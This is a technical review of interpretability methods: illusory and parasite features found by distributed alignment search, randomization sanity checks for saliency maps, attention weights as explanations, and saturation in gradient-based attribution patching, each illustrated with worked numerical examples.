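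Their remedy pulls patched activations towards natural ones during DAS training. For each swap, they find natural inputs whose variables already have the values the swap should produce, average the activations from those inputs, and add a penalty for the patched activation's distance from that average. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty instead of the usual DAS objective cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variation in how well the learned maps worked on unfamiliar classes.

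The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues stress that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They showed better transfer only on small artificial tasks. The remedy also requires natural inputs with the right combination of values, which may not exist. For example, adding the ones digits in 27 + 64 always produces a carry, so no real prompt can supply an activation for those digits without one.

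### A direction made from two unrelated parts

Makelov and colleagues had already found a hidden pathway that DAS can exploit. A swap along v can change the output only if the two inputs differ along v and moving along v affects the output. v can meet both conditions by combining two different directions, one that meets the first condition and another that meets the second.

They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs

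y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Here h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so the paper calls it disconnected. The paper calls h₂ dormant because h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. The signal travels through h₃. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output exactly, even though v doesn't involve h₃.

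They looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task. They used DAS to find a direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. They searched the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which an earlier circuit study had found to contribute very little, and separately searched the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden dimensions but writes to only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output.

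The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the swap.

| Swapped part | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means invisible to the three heads that copy the name.)

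The last row is the strongest evidence against the MLP direction. Swapping the whole activation also swaps any information the MLP carries about name position, yet this slightly strengthened the model's original preference. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. The residual-stream direction did much better. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, so DAS can also find real features.

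They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along a learned MLP direction could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

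Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a real feature will usually have a disconnected part, because nothing forces one layer's activations to vary only in ways that affect the next layer, and that removing this part is therefore an unfair test. They apply the test to h₃ in the copying network, the one direction that everybody accepts as real. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so just 20% of the effect remains.

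This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector to length 1, the length Makelov and colleagues use when they define a swap. After rescaling, the same swap gives hidden numbers of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. The connected part of the illusory direction points the same way, so it also keeps its full effect. The test therefore can't distinguish a real direction from an illusory one in a network with a single output number. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part can point in many directions and the two learned directions gave very different results.

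Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS hadn't found anything in the MLP. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with about 85% in a successful study of their own. They add that the percentage of preference removed can be misleading, because a drop in the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as removing about 50% of the preference. That's true, but GPT-2 starts from odds of roughly 33 to 1 on this task. Removing 46.7% of that preference, on the logarithmic scale Makelov and colleagues use, leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial shift but too small to change most answers.

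Their criticism of the experiment on facts is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. This training may only have found a direction that makes the model produce the source's answer, which is little evidence of where the model stores facts.

Both teams agree on the basic measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Accepting only directions with high interchange accuracy would therefore have avoided this mistake, but the result doesn't show whether high accuracy is enough in general.

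### Perfect accuracy on random networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that swapping in real activations isn't enough if the map can be arbitrarily flexible. DAS normally uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is an invertible map that aligns the two perfectly. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can lead to every possible output.

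Roughly, if every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input, look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and produce an activation that leads to the desired answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

They confirmed this on the name task, where their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. The maps also aligned the task with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't perform it. Flexible probes have a similar weakness because they can memorise meaningless labels.

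Requiring the map to be linear blocks this result, but a linear map may miss features that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. But they also found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as Pythia's training progressed, so comparing the maps needed for trained and random models may reveal something that accuracy alone doesn't.

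### A gender neuron that controls verbs

Linear maps aren't safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. A copy of the model has one extra neuron, which is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

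Call this neuron g, and suppose another coordinate, n, controls the verb. The model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive.

| Start of sentence | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −1 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | +1 | −1 | is |

Now use the linear map

z₁ = g, z₂ = n − g.

It is invertible, because g = z₁ and n = z₁ + z₂. The man's sentence has z = (−1, 0) and the woman's has z = (1, −2). Swapping z₁ from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1. The model then writes "The man next to the counter are". The opposite swap gives n = −3, so the verb stays singular. A researcher who saw only these swaps could conclude that feminine subjects make the model write plural verbs.

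The model doesn't do this. The map forces n to change whenever g changes, because it keeps n − g fixed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough relative to their distance from the point where the output changes.

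The paper's illustration uses a single direction at 45 degrees to both g and n, as a rotation would. With the numbers above, that swap would move n only from −1 to 0, because a rotation can't amplify a signal. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and +3 instead, the same swap would move n to 2 and change the verb. Limiting DAS to rotations therefore makes parasites harder to form but doesn't rule them out.

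A check for unnatural activations may not catch them. The patched activation in the example has g = 1 and n = 1, which is what "The women next to the counter" would normally produce. Makelov and colleagues' illusion requires a direction that is dormant on ordinary inputs, but a parasite can use one that is always active.

### Agreement and addition

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasites in unmodified models. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences so that swapping the subject's gender would change the verb's number. Some maps were rotations, and others added a small linear transformation of two dimensions, which allows stretching.

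On Qwen2-1.5B, the best stretching map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, and the best rotation by about 8. On GPT-2 medium, the rotation did as well as the stretching map, multiplying the odds by about 13 compared with about 12. For comparison, a map for genuine subject-verb agreement on Pythia-1B gave a factor of about 74.

Researchers probably wouldn't believe the gender result, because these models write "the woman is" on ordinary sentences, so the proposed algorithm fails before anyone swaps activations. The addition result is more worrying because the algorithm and the model normally give the same answers.

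Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods proposed a carry variable to explain how, which is a reasonable guess. Rotations couldn't find this variable, but maps that also allow stretching could, and they worked best at layer 20. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained new maps for each amount from 1 to 9, so that swapping the carry would change the answer by that amount instead of by 10. Each map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time.

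No correct method of addition uses a carry worth 3. Since the maps could link the carry signal to nearly any change in the answer, their success with a carry worth 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable at that point. This experiment is a control for interventions, as Hewitt and Liang's meaningless labels were for probes.

Removing the two dimensions found with the map lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is a little larger than chance would usually cause, but the model doesn't need those dimensions to add. Other components may have compensated for the loss, as the paper acknowledges, and Llama may encode a carry variable non-linearly. The experiment therefore undermines one piece of evidence for the variable but doesn't show that it doesn't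 exist.

Another experiment used short reviews of films and meals. The learned map made a review's topic control whether Llama called its sentiment positive or negative. Swapping the topic made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label, although the adjectives stayed the same.

### A probe joined to a steering direction

A learned swap reads from the source and writes to the base. Reading requires a direction that distinguishes the inputs, which is what a linear probe finds, and writing requires a direction that changes the output. DAS trains both together. High interchange accuracy shows that both directions exist, but not that the model connects them when there is no intervention.

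The old mistake of treating readable information as used information therefore recurs almost unchanged. It is arguably more tempting here, because the output changes and the method has "causal" in its name. Unlike a probe, DAS does establish that the written change affects behaviour, but the claim that the feature on the reading side normally causes that change is doubtful.

Whole-activation patching avoids this problem because it has no trained map that could join unrelated directions. For a learned direction, the best protection is evidence about which components write to it and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues had both kinds of evidence for their residual-stream direction. The heads that steer the model away from predicting the repeated name write to it, and it closely matches what the name-copying heads read.

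For genuine number agreement in Pythia, ordinary singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. But in the gender and carry maps, ordinary inputs separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other.

Parasite features don't yet count as a rediscovery. The benchmark reported a failure to find the carry variable, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't name a published study that mistook a parasite for a real feature. Some earlier DAS results could still contain one. Retraining the map for an algorithm the model can't be using, such as one with a carry worth 3, would check this with little compute. On a single GPU, training a map for one layer took Sutter, Yao and colleagues 2 minutes for Pythia-1B and 95 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

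## Does a saliency map describe the model or the input?

A saliency method can produce a convincing map while using hardly anything that the network learned, because the structure in the map can come from the input. People tend to trust a map that outlines the bird in a photograph of a bird, for example, but that outline is already in the photograph. The maps that researchers train for swapping activations have a similar weakness, since they can supply a connection that the network lacks.

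### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Plain gradient maps look noisy. Researchers tried to clean them up by changing how the gradient passes backwards through each ReLU. Let y be the ReLU's input when the network processes the image, and R the gradient that arrives from the layer above. The value T that continues towards the pixels is:

- gradient: T = R if y > 0, otherwise 0
- deconvolution: T = R if R > 0, otherwise 0
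- guided backpropagation: T = R if both y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation gives the sharpest pictures of the three. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested whether these pictures depend on the neuron they are meant to explain. They ran an image through AlexNet, a convolutional classifier, and recorded which ReLUs were on and which value max-pooling kept from each small window (it keeps only the largest). They then worked backwards from the most active neuron, another random neuron, and a random mixture of all neurons. The pictures barely changed, particularly for deep layers.

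They concluded that the pictures come mainly from the recorded on-off pattern, which depends on the image, and much less from the choice of neuron. Researchers could easily miss this because they usually choose an image that strongly activates the neuron. If a neuron responds to houses and the image shows a house, a picture of a house looks like a good explanation even if the method would produce the same picture for any neuron.

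*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why this happens. It proves that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the researcher chooses.

A two-pixel patch can illustrate the idea with four filters, a = (1, 1), b = (1, −1), c = (−1, 1) and d = (−1, −1). Each filter feeds two ReLU units. The first has an output weight of +1 for every class, and the second has a negative weight that depends on the class. For filters a to d, these negative weights are −1, −3, −2 and −2 for "cat", and −3, −1, −1 and −2 for "dog". On the patch (1, 0), only filters a and b give a positive value, so only their units are on. Guided backpropagation ignores the negative weights, so for both classes it gives a + b = (2,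 0), which is a brighter copy of the patch.

| Patch | Class | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | cat | (−2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | dog | (−2, −2) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | cat | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | dog | (−2, −2) | (0, 2) |

Unlike the gradient, guided backpropagation depends only on the patch and not on the class. In practice the positive weights aren't all equal, but with many random filters the differences average out. The filters that respond to a patch point towards it on average, and their other components cancel. This is easier with small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough to recover a patch with an error below 0.1.

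Their proof doesn't directly cover trained weights, so they also tested VGG-16, a trained convolutional classifier, on a picture of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution gave almost the same picture for every class they tried, while the gradient map changed greatly. (Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that gradient maps barely changed either, so the evidence on plain gradients is less consistent.)

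### Randomizing the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this concern into two tests that work for any method. If a map describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is removed.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests. The model randomization test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. A variant randomizes a single layer and leaves the others as trained. The data randomization test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorized over 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so any map that explains the relationship between images and their correct labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

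They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on photographs, and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with their signs
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores, which ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the class
- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch
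- the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges

A gradient map compared with pure noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four. High scores therefore reflect a real resemblance.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the class score at each pixel | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially with shuffled labels |
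| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their average gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Signs changed, but outlines remained |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Signs changed, but outlines remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Keeps only positive gradients at active ReLUs | Failed |
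| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |

One network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network whose weights were all random. The map therefore could not be used to check whether the trained network had relied on the right bones.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients are harder to judge because both multiply by the image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient, and only the digit can appear in the map. Random weights scramble the signs within the digit, and the rank correlation between the signed scores and the original ones fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers. But the absolute scores remained correlated, and a person looking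 at the maps would still see the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to edge detectors, which highlight sharp changes in brightness without using a model. But even the plain gradient can pick out edges. In a network with one convolutional layer whose outputs are summed, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs stays the same across a flat region and changes at an edge. An outline in a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the network used the outline, and it doesn't prove that the method ignores the network.

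### Can a good method fail the test?

The first reply came from Sundararajan and Taly, who argued in 2018 that integrated gradients pass the randomization test if researchers compare the signed scores, which fits Adebayo and colleagues' own measurements. Reading the signs gives information that depends on the weights, but someone who looks only at which regions are bright may see much the same picture for a random network.

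Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorted the results. A handwritten digit fills most of its image. A good map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to it too because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can therefore match even if the method works.

Researchers tested saliency methods on tasks where the right answer requires ignoring part of the image. In one task, they placed two photographs, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation also passed a simpler test, in which a network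 had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the model. Training changes which ReLUs are on and where positive gradients can flow, and this can suppress a whole region. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient. That conclusion doesn't follow for a doctor reading a bone X-ray, because a method that responds to the model on a specially designed task can still give the same map for trained and random networks on the doctor's task.

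Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make a different objection. Many researchers had started to use the size of the change to rank methods, but noise changes the most. Between two patches A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of about 0, which makes the second fraction very small. A program that ignored both the model and the image and printed random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success may come from this.

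They also show that a faithful map shouldn't change completely, for three reasons.

If the lower layers ignore part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on that part whatever the upper layers do. A good map should leave the lake blank both before and after someone randomizes those upper layers.

Large activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. Suppose a layer has equally many large and small activations, and the large ones are ten times the size. If the large ones push a neuron up, the chance that the small ones push it up by more than the large ones do is about 3%, according to their theorem.

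Skip connections carry information around a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the saliency map barely changed, but the model's scores for the 1,000 classes also remained strongly correlated with the originals.

A method can therefore fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did better than gradients and integrated gradients on an occlusion test, a version of the pixel-deletion test that blurs the highest-scoring regions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because blurring removes the most information where the image has the most detail, so even a plain edge detector might do well. Binder and several of the coauthors helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which had scored poorly on the randomization test and well on the occlusion test. Their involvement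 in LRP is no reason to doubt the mathematics.

They recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights have some effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for such methods, similarly treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for different classes, and none of these replies explains why. Comparing maps across classes uses one trained network with its weights intact, so it doesn't require deciding how much a map should change after randomization. The similarity of these maps remains the strongest evidence against using guided backpropagation to explain why a network chose one class over another.

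### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers could use attention weights as a saliency map without computing gradients, and many people took a large weight on a token as a sign that the token was important to the answer.

Jain and Wallace challenged this in 2019, on text models that mostly used attention on top of recurrent networks. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) summarise their two main findings in *In Transformer We Trust?*. Attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. Jain and Wallace could also often find a very different set of weights, focused on other words, that left the model's prediction virtually unchanged.

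The second result can happen because a head's output is a weighted average. If two tokens both have the value −2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give −2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If the second token had the value +1 instead, swapping the weights would change the output from −1.7 to 0.7. Recurrent networks make similar values likely because the state at each word also contains information about earlier words.

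Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later in 2019, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input, with the rest of the model fixed, so their results didn't show that training could produce a model that attended in the alternative way.

The reply seems right that attention weights don't have to be unique to be correct. In the example with two equal values, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correctly record where the output came from, even though other weights would have produced the same output. The disagreement between attention weights and gradients isn't decisive either, since a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. But attention weights record only how much a head reads from each position, which is narrower than importance, because a head can read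 a lot from a position that contributes little to the answer.

Transformers add another problem, because the vector at a position comes to represent more than its own token. *LLMs Explain't* traced the residual stream and found that the similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially by the middle layers. A large attention weight on the position of "bank" in a late layer may therefore reflect information from "river" that an earlier layer moved there. Mondal and Jagtap describe attention rollout, which is meant to account for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. It agreed better with the model's predictions than raw attention did.

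*LLMs Explain't* also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the scores from which attention weights are computed, and swapped positions. The attention maps still looked linguistically structured. These changes resemble a randomization test, but they left the trained weights in place. A head that always attends to the previous token, for example, produces the same diagonal for a sentence and for a jumble of words. The diagonal reflects a real property of the model but reveals almost nothing about how the model handled this particular sentence, which is the reverse of guided backpropagation's problem.

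Attention maps do share one limitation with guided backpropagation. A transformer computes its attention weights before it produces any class scores, so the map is the same whether a researcher wants to explain the score for "cat" or for "dog". Mondal and Jagtap report that rollout tends to highlight every object in an image that contains several, while a method that also propagates relevance back from the chosen class can separate them.

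### Integrated gradients on BERT

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the model randomization test on a transformer. They trained BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, then randomized it layer by layer, starting from the output, and repeated the randomization ten times per layer. This changed the token scores from integrated gradients, whose median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero.

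On Inception, by contrast, integrated gradients kept the outlines of the image. Removing the multiplication by the input roughly halved the SSIM score, and the maps then looked random from the third randomized layer on. This is good evidence that the outlines came from the multiplication.

The same multiplication does less harm in text because of how researchers turn a vector into one score. A token's embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so they add up the results:

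token score = Σ_d (x_d − b_d) · G_d,

where x is the token's embedding, b the baseline embedding and G the average gradient between the two. Embedding coordinates can be positive or negative and have no visible pattern like the shape of a digit. With random gradients, the terms vary in sign and largely cancel.

This protection depends on adding signed terms. Suppose the baseline is zero and two tokens have the embeddings (3, −4) and (0.3, −0.4). If the gradient is (1, 1) for both, their scores are −1 and −0.1. If the first token's gradient changes to (1, −1), its score becomes 7 while the second token's stays the same. But some researchers take the length of the product vector instead of its sum. The lengths are 5 and 0.5 with either set of gradients, because length ignores the signs and largely reflects the size of the embedding. A token map built this way could fail the test even though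 Kokhlikyan and colleagues' version passed.

They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. This is hard to establish from their measurements, because they mainly used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used signed rank correlation for both, the median was close to zero for Inception as well as BERT, with or without the multiplication. The text maps did lose their visible structure, which matters to a reader, but much of the numerical difference may come from the choice of measure. The averages also covered only ten examples.

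### Vision transformers

Kokhlikyan and colleagues changed the type of input and the architecture at the same time. Tests on vision transformers change only the architecture, because the inputs are still images.

Early tests were mostly informal. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) reports that a detector's maps became meaningless when all its weights were random, and treats this as passing the test. When only the transformer part was random and the convolutional part was trained, the maps were noisy but showed some highlights on relevant objects. Those highlights presumably came from the trained convolutional layers, as Binder and colleagues' argument would predict. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measured how much a modified vision transformer's maps changed, and found a large change once all blocks were random.

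*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) made a much larger comparison, using 565 photographs. It randomized the convolutional and linear layers of VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. The table gives the similarity between each method's original and final maps. "Rank" is the rank correlation of absolute scores, and "edges" is the HOG correlation.

| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, edges | ViT-B/16, rank | ViT-B/16, edges |
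|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | 0.131 | 0.867 |

Integrated gradients kept about as much structure on the transformer as on the convolutional network. This suggests that the better result on BERT came from the use of text, the way researchers computed token scores, or the signed measure, and not from the transformer architecture.

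LIME and KernelSHAP stand out because almost all of their edge structure survived. Both methods work as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are regions of similar colour whose borders tend to follow the edges of objects.
2. Hide different combinations of superpixels and record the model's output each time.
3. Fit a simple formula, output ≈ w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden.
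4. Give every pixel in superpixel j the score wⱼ.

The borders between regions come from the image before the model is run, so the model affects only the scores. If a bird, a branch and the sky score 0.8, 0.1 and −0.3 with the trained model and −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 with a random one, the two maps rank the regions differently but contain the same outline of a bird.

LIME and KernelSHAP do depend on the model, despite the edge correlation of about 0.86. KernelSHAP's scores changed a great deal after randomization, with rank correlations of 0.075 and 0.131. On a third network, ResNet-50, the randomized model's output no longer depended on the superpixels, and both methods correctly gave a blank map. However, a person may mistakenly attribute the neat outline to the model. Comparing the superpixel scores wⱼ directly, without drawing them on the image, would remove the resemblance that comes from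 the outline.

In the ViT-B/16 test, the paper left several parts of the transformer at their trained values, including the query, key and value weights, the position embeddings and the normalisation layers. Some of the similarity between maps may therefore come from these trained parts. This matters most for maps based on attention, because the query and key weights determine where each head attends. Attention rollout's rank correlation of only 0.120 was measured with those weights still trained.

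The paper's own method shows why a map that highlights the right object is poor evidence that it describes the model. One version put 71% of its total score inside the object's true outline on ViT-B/16, compared with 64% for the best existing method. Yet after the model's weights were randomized, its maps kept a rank correlation of 0.450 with the originals, higher than any existing method in the comparison. The routes by which the method traces the output back through the network changed almost completely, even when the maps did not. This suggests that the sensitivity to the weights is lost when the method adds up the routes into one score per pixel. But users see only the map, and the paper acknowledges that a map that fails the randomization test is still inadequate for debugging.

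### Large language models

Hardly anyone seems to have published a model randomization test of token attributions in a large language model in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), instead tested how much explanations vary with the random seed used in training. It trained 200 copies of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify text, changing only the seed, then compared the LRP token scores of copies with similar accuracy on texts where they all gave the same answer.

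All 200 copies started from the same pretrained weights, so most of what they had learned was the same. If their token scores differ, the explanation depends on random differences in training. Agreement could mean that the copies share a real strategy or that the scores mostly reflect the text, and only a comparison with random weights could tell which.

Such a test would take fairly little compute, because a random network needs no training. It would have to randomize the attention weights too, and report signed and unsigned scores separately. Randomizing the layers while keeping the trained embeddings would also show how much of a token's score comes from its embedding, as the equivalent baseline does for probes. Until someone does this, the result on BERT is weak evidence about today's language models, which are far larger and usually generate text instead of choosing between two labels.

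### Which methods repeated the failure?

The guided backpropagation result has no clear repeat on transformers. The method's rule is defined for ReLUs, and ViT-B/16 uses the smoother GELU, so the method would need changes to work there. The plain gradient passed the test on both kinds of image network, but Binder and colleagues' point about noise means that the test is easy to pass.

The failure recurred most closely with integrated gradients on ViT-B/16, where multiplying by the image preserved part of the map, as it had on convolutional networks in 2018. With LIME and KernelSHAP, only the visual part of the problem recurred, as the outlines survived but the scores changed. Integrated gradients on BERT did not show the failure, at least when researchers summed signed scores.

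None of these cases counts as a rediscovery yet, since that would require a transformer study that drew a wrong conclusion from such a map and was later corrected. Attention weights come closer, because many people read them as explanations of transformers after the 2019 dispute. But attention maps usually mislead for a different reason. The weights are part of the model's computation, but people wrongly treat them as a measure of how much each word mattered.

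## Which failures on transformers are old and which are new?

Some failures follow from a method's formula and can happen on almost any network, so old warnings about them should carry over to transformers. Others happen only in networks with a particular component, so old warnings about those may not carry over.

### Why a gradient can miss an important input

Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens. Softmax turns their scores into weights that add up to 1, and the weight on the first token is

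w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the first token's score minus the second's. If the first token has the value 1 and the second has the value 0, the head outputs w. The slope of this curve is w(1 − w), which is close to zero whenever the head attends almost entirely to one token.

The head outputs 0.9997 on one prompt, where s = 8, and 0.0003 on another, where s = −8. Copying the second prompt's score into the first run lowers the output by 0.9993, because the head switches from one token to the other. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 16 × 0.000335, or about 0.005, which is nearly 200 times too small.

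Researchers call this saturation. An inactive ReLU causes the same problem, so an input that mattered could have a gradient of zero in the network with three hidden units.

Sundararajan and colleagues addressed the problem in 2017 with integrated gradients, which average the slope along a straight line between two inputs. In the example, the slope at s = −4.8, −1.6, 1.6, 4.8 and 8 averages 0.0592, which gives a predicted drop of 0.947, close to the true 0.9993.

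### Saturation in attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model, far too many to patch one at a time. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models in 2022, estimates all the effects at once:

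estimated effect = (a_other − a_original) · ∂L/∂a,

where a is a component's activation on each prompt, L is the chosen measure of the output, and the gradient comes from the original prompt. This takes two runs of the model and one gradient calculation.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call the version for connections between components "essentially identical" to a 2017 method for scoring input tokens. This version therefore has the same weakness when a gradient is near zero.

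Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching effects on Pythia-12B. Many of the important components that the estimates missed were queries and keys, the vectors whose products give the attention scores. Patching these often changed the attention weights a lot, as in the example. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which gives the true drop of 0.9993 in the example. Applying it to all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra runs.

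They also found that the estimates for some important components were too small for a different reason. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second path by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is ten times too small. To fix this, they repeat the gradient calculation once per layer, blocking the paths through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the path that subtracts 9 would leave the direct contribution of 10.

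Cancellation between direct and indirect paths doesn't explain every case, though. Of the three worst-missed neurons that this remedy corrected, one had no direct effect. Perhaps several indirect paths cancelled each other.

Hanna and colleagues used integrated gradients instead. They blended the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps and averaged the gradients. They used the resulting scores to find circuits in GPT-2 small for six tasks, and replaced the value of every connection outside each circuit with its value on the other prompt. A circuit scored 1 if it performed as well as the whole model and 0 if it did no better than the whole model on the other prompt.

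Integrated gradients helped a great deal on some tasks. For subject-verb agreement, circuits found by plain attribution patching failed completely until they included 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The integrated version avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP, which the task requires. On the name-completion task, however, both versions levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching soon passed 0.8, so saturation probably wasn't the main problem there.

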